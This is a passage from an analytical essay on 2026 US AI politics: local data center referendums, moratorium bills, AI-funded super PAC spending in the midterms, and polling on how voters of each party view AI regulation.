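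Few people chose a candidate mainly because of AI. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said in the same discussion that AI came last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1%. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite another poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The difference between the questions probably explains the gap, because a person can name several major factors but only one main one. A local ballot measure avoids this problem for opponents of data centers, because voters can reject a data center without giving up a candidate they prefer on other issues.

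### How a local ban works

On December 15, voters in Mandan, North Dakota, a city of about 24,000 people, will decide on a measure prompted by Stark Power's plan to build a data center there. The company has not begun construction and still needs the city's approval. Measure 1, as described in McCauley (2026), *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, would prohibit data centers that together need 25 megawatts of electricity or more, in the city and the territory it controls. Because the limit applies to the total, a company could not avoid it by building three 10-megawatt centers next to each other. The measure needs a simple majority to pass.

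Mandan's limit of 25 megawatts is roughly what 20,000 American homes use on average, about twice as many homes as the city has. The limit is reasonable for a city worried about its power supply but poorly suited to preventing dangerous AI. A cluster of 10,000 advanced chips could exceed SB 53's computing threshold in about four months. If each chip used 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster would need 20 megawatts, which Mandan would still allow. The measure would keep out the largest AI data centers, which need far more than 25 megawatts, but their owners could build them elsewhere.

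The industry's only win on November 3 was also in North Dakota. In Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, about 75% of voters rejected limits on large industrial developments, including data centers, according to a Fortune article quoted in Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). The data center company Applied Digital had already started building there. Residents may have been protecting the tax revenue from a project they expected to have anyway, whereas Mandan's voters can still block theirs.

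### State and federal moratorium bills

Opponents have had much less success above the local level. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centers. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it because legislators had not exempted a project planned for a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The Maine towns of North Berwick, Peru, Wells and Wiscasset voted for their own limits that year.

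Campaigners in Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts, but they did not get the 413,487 signatures they needed by July 1. They now hope to put it on the ballot in 2027, a year after Ohio communities voted on 21 local measures.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on building AI data centers until the country has safeguards against harms such as unsafe AI, lost jobs and higher electricity bills. Congress has not passed it, and it will expire in January. Irwin and colleagues write that people had treated such bans as "merely political signaling from the left" until the November votes. Progressives now want moratoriums, while many business-friendly Democrats prefer community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises a town money, jobs or other help in return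 for its consent.

Some states may act sooner than Congress. *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centers. Ghosts in the Machine cites a Cleanview estimate that governors who have pledged a pause lead states with over 40% of the country's planned data center capacity. These pledges are not laws, and Maine's moratorium failed even after the legislature passed it.

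### Why one campaign produced laws

The superintelligence statement drew more than 50,000 signatures but had no legal effect. Opponents of data centers could use zoning and referendum laws that had existed for generations. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a public vote on the city council's approval of up to $50 billion in bonds for data center equipment. No American town has the power to prohibit superintelligence, and an effective ban would require at least an act of Congress and probably an agreement with China.

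A law about data centers is also much easier to write than one about superintelligence. Officials can measure 25 megawatts or 2,500 square feet, but scientists disagree about what superintelligence is and how close companies are to building it.

The two campaigns also differ in what counts as success. Mandan's voters get what they want if the city rejects Stark Power's data center and the company builds it in another state, but the signatories fail if the United States prohibits superintelligence and another country builds it. Towns could therefore act one by one, while many people who fear superintelligence will not support a halt by one company or country. This difference also suggests that the doomer label hurt the superintelligence campaign less than the nature of its demand did. Data center opponents also struggled once they needed a whole state or Congress to act, although they were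 asking for something more familiar.

### Whether the two movements want the same thing

People protested against data centers nationwide in July 2026. Separately, campaigners published an open letter that month asking for control over the pace of AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covers both.

Residents who oppose data centers and AI safety advocates have different aims. Suppose a developer uses almost no water, builds its own quiet power plant, lowers local electricity bills and pays for a new school. Many residents would have no complaint left, but a safety advocate would still object if the company planned to train a superintelligence there. The same advocate might welcome a noisy data center that used a lot of water but ran only medical software, since the superintelligence statement would permit it.

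The movements do share a distrust of AI companies, and many people may hold both sets of concerns. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that people focused on everyday grievances do not necessarily dismiss catastrophe: "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. The article reports that safety advocates have long feared everyday issues would push extinction off the legislative agenda, but suggests those issues could instead help put it there. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, safety advocates had also preferred to work from inside laboratories, think tanks and government, so they had little practice at organizing towns.

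An alliance between safety advocates and data center opponents would have drawbacks for both. A safety campaign that opposed all construction would lose potential allies in the building trades unions, which defend the data centers their members build. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* calls data centers "a slippery target" for this reason, and because their effects are local. Data center opponents would adopt an argument about extinction that they do not need to win a zoning vote. The Sanders bill combines the two causes by making construction wait for protections against both higher utility bills and unsafe AI. But a legislator who only wanted to calm angry residents could instead offer them a benefit agreement, which would meet most of their demands but none of the safety advocates'.

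## AI money in the 2026 midterm elections

While towns in ten states voted on data centers, AI companies, their investors and their critics were trying to influence who won seats in Congress. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, found that AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on contests for 68 House and Senate seats. Parts of each camp had become coalitions in Sabatier's sense, with staff, shared plans and lists of allies and opponents.

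### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). These donors have given $125 million in total, including later gifts and the firm's own money, according to federal filings cited in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state AI laws.

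Its founders copied the structure of Fairshake, a network of super PACs that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish its critics in Congress. The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. By early November it had given each $20 million.

An opposing network, Public First, started a few months later. Two former members of Congress run its partisan arms, according to Citation Needed's tracker. Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs Jobs and Democracy, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, runs Defending Our Values. Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal efforts to block state laws without adequate rules to replace them.

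Public First's money is harder to follow, because much of it comes through a nonprofit, Public First Action, that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had given the nonprofit $40 million in two donations, in February and July, on the condition that none of it be used to influence elections. The condition restricts the network less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use this money for public education and spend other donations on campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave the network $1 million. The nonprofit's organizers told Axios that it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Federal filings show only about $24 million going from the nonprofit to the network's super PACs.

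Each network's fundraising helped the other's. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that had objected to parts of SB 1047, believes that investors set up Leading the Future because Anthropic was backing state AI laws. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg 2026), he doubted that any of it would have happened without "Anthropic trying to advance those laws." Public First's founders were responding to Leading the Future, and they credited anger at the industry's spending for raising $20 million in ten days in June.

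The common newspaper descriptions of this as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic, or between opponents and supporters of regulation, don't fit well. Carson says that OpenAI employees have donated to Public First. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office points out that both networks support some guardrails and agree on much about protecting children online. Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter and endorsed SB 1047, is among the reported donors to a third group, Innovation Council Action, which favors deregulation and has pledged about $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026).

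Two AI populist groups joined during the campaign. Guardrails Alliance, which filed its first reports in July, gets its money from AI industry employees and two unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together is funded by Democratic donors and led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes both groups as believing that the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic," which, taken literally, would also hurt Public First.

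### New York's 12th district

The networks' largest fight was over a House seat in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the June 23 primary effectively chose its next representative. Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, was one of the main candidates.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Groups that wanted AI rules spent nearly $19 million for him, including about $15 million from Public First, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, which made the race the most expensive House primary of the year. About two thirds of that was AI money.

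Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblymember whom neither AI network had backed. Lasher won 39% of the vote. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you." But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

Leading the Future had therefore helped keep Bores out of Congress, but it probably had not changed how the district's representative would vote. Defeating him may still have been worth $8 million to its donors. Kovacevich thought the networks were "sending a signal to other politicians," one warning that sponsors of AI rules would face well-funded opposition and the other promising them well-funded support. Bores's defeat makes the warning more credible, but it weakens the promise because $19 million was not enough for him to win.

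The AI money probably did not decide the race. Lasher was the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him. Bores might have lost by more without Public First, or won without Leading the Future. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an Intercept investigation.

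This one race also distorts the national totals, making AI super PACs appear to strongly prefer Democrats. White found that they spent $50.2 million to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million to benefit Republicans. She sorted spending by the party it helped, so the $8.1 million spent against Bores counts as helping Democrats because it helped his primary rivals. Without the $27 million spent for and against him, the Democratic total falls to about $23 million, less than the Republican one.

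After June the networks became much more cautious. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, when Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and feared losing their jobs to AI.

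### What the advertisements talked about

Voters could easily have seen many of these groups' advertisements without learning that AI was involved. Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future paid for a Think Big advertisement in Utah that praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA," and for an American Mission advertisement in Texas that praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior." Like those two, the advertisements that Public First's two arms ran in Texas, one pro-Trump and one anti-Trump for different candidates, did not mention AI.

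A television advertisement for Gober praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China," according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and cryptocurrency groups mostly promised to resist Trump and support liberal policies, Fortune (2026) reported.

This makes sense for a group that wants allies in Congress, because it can help elect someone who knows who paid for the help without having to persuade voters that its view of AI is right. The advertisements relied on party cues of the kind Cohen tested and did not mention the camps. The rival sides of the AI dispute therefore spent tens of millions of dollars but did little to teach voters that the dispute had two sides.

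Candidates were more willing to talk about technology than the AI groups were. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews attacked her opponent, Darline Graham, over her AI money by calling her "Data Center Darline." One pro-industry group, Alliance for a Better Future, did defend AI openly. It supported a Republican in Kansas, who lost, with an advertisement that promoted the technology and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit.

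### Primaries, safe seats and close races

Leading the Future's candidates won 25 of 28 primaries by the count on Lieu's website, and Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who lost.

Many of those wins are weak evidence of the groups' influence. White describes a strategy of spending modest sums on candidates who are almost certain to win, which earns or rewards their loyalty and raises the group's success rate. For example, Think Big spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary, although he led by 15 to 20 points. Of the contests in which AI and cryptocurrency groups spent money, 61% were safe, but those received only 18% of the money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Because of the safe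 wins, a spokesman could still claim a success rate of about 92%.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest expense in a close race was the $4.8 million that it and an allied super PAC spent backing Graham, who lost to Andrews by 51.1% to 46.7%. Its overall record in close races depends on which races are counted.

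| Group | Contests counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Primaries | Won 25 of 28 |
| Leading the Future | South Carolina's Senate race only | Lost 1 of 1 |
| Leading the Future | South Carolina, Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st | Lost 3 of 3 |
| Leading the Future | The same three and Florida's 25th | Won 1 of 4 |
| Public First | Democrats named by Gage | Won 4 of 4 |
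| Public First | Republicans named by Gage | Won 1 of 5 |
| AI populist groups | Candidates they opposed in the general election | All 10 lost |

The one win in the fourth row was Jared Moskowitz's. Think Big, on the industry side, spent about $260,000 backing Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, while the Republican arm of Public First, on the safety side, spent $857,000 backing his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. People who equate the camps with the parties would expect the opposite.

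The best-known winner among the Democrats Public First supported was Scott Wiener, who won Pelosi's seat in California's 11th district, in San Francisco. The national swing to the Democrats does not explain his win, because San Francisco would have elected a Democrat in any year. Writing two contested AI bills did not keep him from winning, but he may not have needed Public First's help, since he had represented the city in the state senate for years.

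### Reading results in a wave year

Democrats did far better than almost anyone had predicted. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might finish with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

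A group that opposed Republicans in close races was therefore going to look powerful. Gage reports that the AI populists went "11 for 11" against their targets, but both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had an even chance of losing and the races were independent, the chance of all nine losing would be 1 in 512. If the wave gave each a 90% chance of losing, the chance would be about 39%, even if the groups had spent nothing. The real chance would be higher still, because a national swing moves many races together.

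The tenth candidate Guardrails Alliance opposed, Jimmy Gomez, is a better test of its method because he is a Democrat from Los Angeles, so the Democratic wave should have helped him. But one race is too little evidence to show that the method works.

A better test would compare the targeted Republicans with Republicans in similar districts where AI groups spent nothing. If the targeted ones did noticeably worse, the spending might have mattered. Even that comparison would be difficult, since campaigns choose targets who already look weak. In North Carolina's 1st district, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against the Republican Laurie Buckhout, who lost by about three points. The spending could have decided the race, or she could have lost because of the swing alone.

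People with a stake in the results also produced much of the analysis of them. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," although most of the Republicans it backed had lost. Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute, a progressive nonprofit, but warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. White is a longtime critic of the cryptocurrency industry, though her tallies come from public federal filings. Gage's total for AI spending, $72.3 million, comes from a tracker kept by Transformer and is lower than White's. The tracker divides the groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety," which groups Anthropic's allies with unions that distrust AI companies.

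Hashim, whose newsletter supports strong AI rules, concluded that this was not "the AI election," because AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races.

### Two parties or partisan champions

Public First's two-party design was meant to keep AI safety from becoming a Democratic cause. By July, the network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $4.7 million supporting Republicans. Most of the Democratic share went to Bores, and across all other races the network had spent more on Republicans than on Democrats.

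The design won the network few Republican allies. Besides Singer, it backed Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas and Rhett Marques in Alabama, and all of them lost. Marques lost even though the network had spent $960,000 on him in his primary and his district's new boundaries favored Republicans. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the exception, but he owes the cryptocurrency industry far more. Public First spent only about $270,000 on him in his primary, while Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

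None of this shows that Republican voters reject AI safety. The network's Republican candidates lost in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere, and their advertisements often left out AI. But the network fell short of its goal of winning allies in both parties, since most of those it has gained are in one party.

Some advocates think this matters less than people fear. Garrison Lovely, who reported on the SB 1047 campaign, argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026) that a partisan who takes up an already popular idea gains support without making the idea less popular. His evidence comes from other issues. President Trump backed down on tariffs and on his federal operation in Minneapolis after fierce partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which police use to track cars, many conservatives said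 they disliked Sanders but agreed with him. Lovely thinks Trump is the person who most needs persuading about AI, and that the way to reach him is to make the issue impossible to ignore. Since many of the biggest audiences are partisan, he wants safety advocates to accept partisan champions and to fund groups on the right as well.

People usually reply with the example of climate policy. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and in 2008 both parties' presidential candidates promised to cap carbon emissions. A bill to do so failed in the Senate in 2010. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 without a single Republican vote, and in 2025 Republicans canceled or shortened many of its tax credits in the same budget package from which senators had removed the ban on state AI laws. Many of the measures were popular throughout, but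 once climate had become a Democratic issue, Republicans in Congress could oppose them with little political risk.

Lovely limits his argument to issues that are both popular and important to voters, which may be the difference between the two cases. Few voters have ever ranked climate change first. It is less clear whether AI is important enough to voters to qualify. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites, AI rose faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Lovely's examples also concern what presidents stop doing under pressure, whereas a detailed safety law needs votes from legislators who could lose a primary for helping the other party.

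Members of Congress have begun to divide by party on part of AI policy. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes Newsweek's scores for every member, from 1 for an AI skeptic to 5 for an AI booster. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, but scores across AI policy as a whole were largely mixed. That leaves some room for Public First's approach on frontier safety, where the FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties, and less on data centers.

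Both strategies still need Republicans. If Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they need four Republican votes to end debate on an ordinary bill, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Hashim thinks the scale of the Republican defeat will make some Republicans more willing to oppose Trump. If so, the party's losses may bring more Republican votes for AI rules than Public First's defeated Republican candidates would have won in office.

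### What the money has done to legislation

There is little sign so far that the spending stopped AI laws. Newsom signed SB 53 a month after Leading the Future launched, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois then enacted its own frontier law. In July 2026, weeks after Bores lost, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that pro-regulation candidates in the June 2026 primaries were "far from silenced."

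It is also hard to credit Leading the Future with the parts of these laws that it likes. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act after the network launched, but she had other reasons to. Preemption, the network's main goal, was already in the House budget bill in May 2025, three months before the network existed. The delays in Congress since then have clearer causes, mainly disagreement over what states would get in return for giving up their laws.

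Deterrence is hard to observe because a legislator who decides not to write an AI bill rarely announces it. The warning from New York may have deterred people who will never be counted. It would work best on ambitious state legislators like Bores, who write many of these bills and might one day need to win a crowded primary for Congress. But they have also now seen Wiener win, and Lasher win on a similar platform without money from either network.

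Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after November, and expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The companies may oppose regulation less openly, as Hashim predicts, or spend their money earlier and on better-chosen races. Leading the Future, which says that "2028 will show who actually cares," had just over $20 million left after the election.

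## Whether voters divide into the same camps

Voters learned little about the camps from the super PACs' advertisements, and few hold the accelerationists' views. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that, in a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much.

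Suppose an accelerationist voter is someone who expects AI to have a very positive effect on the country and thinks the government regulates it too much. Only 7% of the sample, about 93 people, expected a very positive effect. Of those, 43% said the government had done too little and 53% said it had done about the right amount, leaving about four people who could fit the definition.

The belief that gets people called "doomers" is much more common, at least in a loose form. In a 2025 academic survey described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI would threaten the future of humanity, though many of them may have meant something vaguer than extinction.

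Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested some of the best-known statements about AI on almost 6,200 people without naming the speakers. In the national results, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Senator Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man, and 35% with David Sacks's call to cut red tape. Marc Andreessen's description of AI development as a moral obligation came last, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Toscano and Stone's employer, the Institute for Family Studies, opposes preemption, and the Pope's statement is much harder to object to than Andreessen's. Still, the result suggests that the accelerationist case has only minority support even when people don't know who is making it.

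### Where the parties differ

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, majorities of both parties wanted more regulation, but the gap between them was 24 points. Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the center, nonetheless said that the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue." When the center asked mostly the same people again in June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

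Part of this gap probably reflects who was in office. The question was about the government's record, and Trump was president in 2026. Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to say the government had done about the right amount.

Other surveys fit this explanation. The parties differ least over worry about the technology and most over the politicians in charge of it. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) describes a Pew Research Center survey of both worry about AI and trust in the country to regulate it. The AI Policy Institute, which favors stronger rules, asked about formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

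| Opinion | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | Cobb County Courier, 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Government should review the most advanced models before release | Star-Telegram, 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% | 15 |
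| Trust the United States to regulate AI | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The 65-point gap in the last row was the smallest of the eight policy areas in the survey. The gap was 75 points or more on immigration, inflation and the economy.

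Republicans' and Democrats' views of the companies have also moved apart. The Washington Times (2026) reported results from the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also grew in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, new to the ranking in 2026, had a gap of one point, although Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. These figures do not support the newspaper's statement that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies.

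Voters can agree on AI rules while dividing by party over AI companies. For example, a Democrat and a Republican might both have wanted AI rules in 2024 and had no strong opinion of OpenAI. Two years later, the Democrat might dislike the company because they associate it with Trump's policies, while the Republican might have warmed to it for the same reason. A poll would then show a new partisan gap over OpenAI, even though both would still support a bill requiring safety tests.

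Some beliefs about AI's effects also follow political loyalties. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) summarizes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The researchers grouped people by whether they expected AI to help or replace workers and to benefit or harm consumers, and found that these beliefs correlated with existing political preferences. People who saw a threat wanted government to slow or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

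The public showed little sign of polarizing over AI rules during 2026. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the party gap went from 24 points to 22 on regulation and from 18 to 15 on local data centers. The surveys were only four months apart, however, and the gap may have widened before the first one. Public Citizen cites a YouGov poll from September 2024 in which 83% of Harris supporters and 66% of Trump supporters wanted more regulation of AI. That 17-point gap is smaller than either Annenberg gap on regulation, but the two pollsters asked different questions, and YouGov compared the candidates' supporters, not the parties. There is better evidence that voters have sorted in their views of particular companies and of AI's economic effects, but they have sorted by party, and neither party's voters resemble the accelerationist camp.

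### Safety or innovation

Most of these polls let people ask for more regulation without giving anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead had people choose between two invented proposals at a time for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The survey, run in December 2025, covered 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being picked.

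Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time, and those that put innovation first won about 44%. This 12-point difference was roughly four times the effect of either other feature. Americans preferred government authority to company self-regulation and had no clear preference between national and international rules. People on the left and right had much the same preferences, but that comparison pools all seven countries and could hide a difference among Americans.

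The design itself uses a binary framing, since no proposal could give safety and innovation equal priority. Respondents rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the middle of the scale, so many would probably have accepted a proposal that put either safety or innovation first.

Respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job favored safety less strongly than other respondents. But they favored government authority over company authority more strongly, so they were not simply closer to the industry's position. Lundgren and Tallberg call them elites, but few of them would have been legislators or AI executives, so the result is weak evidence about people who write AI laws.

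Among American local officials, support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, the year the camps got their names. Support among the Republicans rose from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%. State legislators were further apart in 2021, when Jacobson and colleagues found a 29-point gap over formal regulation, but the two surveys used different questions.

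### Experiments on messages about AI

The best experiments on AI messages have tested arguments, not labels. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps the environment, to read that it harms the environment, or to read nothing. Some readers of the messages saw them attributed to a scientist, others to a journalist. Everyone then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to 100.

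The messages changed beliefs much more than policy views. On a similar scale, positive messages raised expectations of AI's environmental effect by about 21 points and negative ones lowered them by 29. Support for regulation averaged 42 among people who read no message. Negative messages raised it by 5 points. Positive messages lowered it by 4, which could easily be due to chance, although the effect was clearer for those attributed to news media, which lowered it by 6. In their summary, the researchers state without qualification that positive messages reduced support for regulation, which is a stronger claim than their results justify.

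Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment that more closely resembled a political campaign. In late 2024 they gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either an invented politician's statement about AI and automation or no statement. An optimistic statement reduced the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 2.6 percentage points, while a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 and a balanced one by 4.

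The statements brought opinions closer together instead of driving people into camps. Those who began with favorable views moved more after the pessimistic statement, and those who began with unfavorable views moved more after the optimistic one. The optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why parties had left the subject alone, but by the fall of 2026 many candidates were campaigning on data centers.

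The statements named no party. No published experiment seems to have attached a party to an AI policy, as Cohen did with welfare plans, and probably none has tested the label "doomer" either. The nearest is *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased, but they were judging the bias of the chatbot, not of a policy. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment scheduled to finish by November 2026, prompts people to think about their own identities and does not test party endorsements.

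Data centers offer a rough substitute. Trump was the industry's most prominent defender, and Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reported in August that the spreading opposition had led him to defend it. Yet in the Annenberg surveys, Republican opposition to a data center in their area rose from 39% in early spring to 54% by midsummer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters still opposed one in November. Opposition might have been higher without Trump's support, but his strong cue was not enough to win a majority of his own party on a question where voters could picture the consequences for themselves.

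### What the exit poll measured

In one survey, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News also found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that only 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country in an October NBC News poll, so the 56% finding may not mean that AI decided the election.

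In *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) asked 3,000 midterm voters what had motivated them. Inflation and the cost of living came first, and health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also mattered. *Reason* argues that the two results fit together, because people's main complaint about data centers is that they could raise electricity prices. On that reading, many of the 56% were voting about their bills. Few of them can have been voting about extinction or frontier models.

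The exit poll also shows that the issue tied voters only weakly to a party. Most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, CBS News reports, but the Republicans who opposed them mostly voted Republican anyway. In a poll by Climate Power, a group that campaigns on climate policy, battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). That might be the beginning of issue ownership, but *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) reported that voters preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration, so the advantage could be a by-product of a very good year for the party.

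### How much opinion has constrained legislators

Public opinion has mattered most where voters decided directly, as on local data center measures. It also influenced candidates. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). It is less clear that this won them votes. Reason notes that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because Republican candidates had turned against data centers too.

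The parties in Congress are further apart on data centers than their voters are. Republican members leaned toward supporting data centers, while most Republican voters opposed one nearby. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found the parties' average scores close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. By Newsweek's count, 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats favored faster AI development. That would be evidence that voters punished them for this position only if Republicans who kept their seats had favored it less often.

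Majorities in both parties have wanted more rules on frontier AI for years, but Congress has passed no safety law. Legislators can also find polling support for either side of the preemption debate. Supporters could cite the spring Annenberg survey, in which 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states and 33% were unsure. Opponents could cite Toscano and Stone, who found that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home. The same voter could give both answers, because the federal government could lead without stopping states from regulating.

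Legislators also had little reason to expect to lose their seats over a vote on AI rules. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' spring survey of senior congressional staff, 93% expected voters' three most important issues to include the cost of living, and 6% expected them to include AI and data centers.
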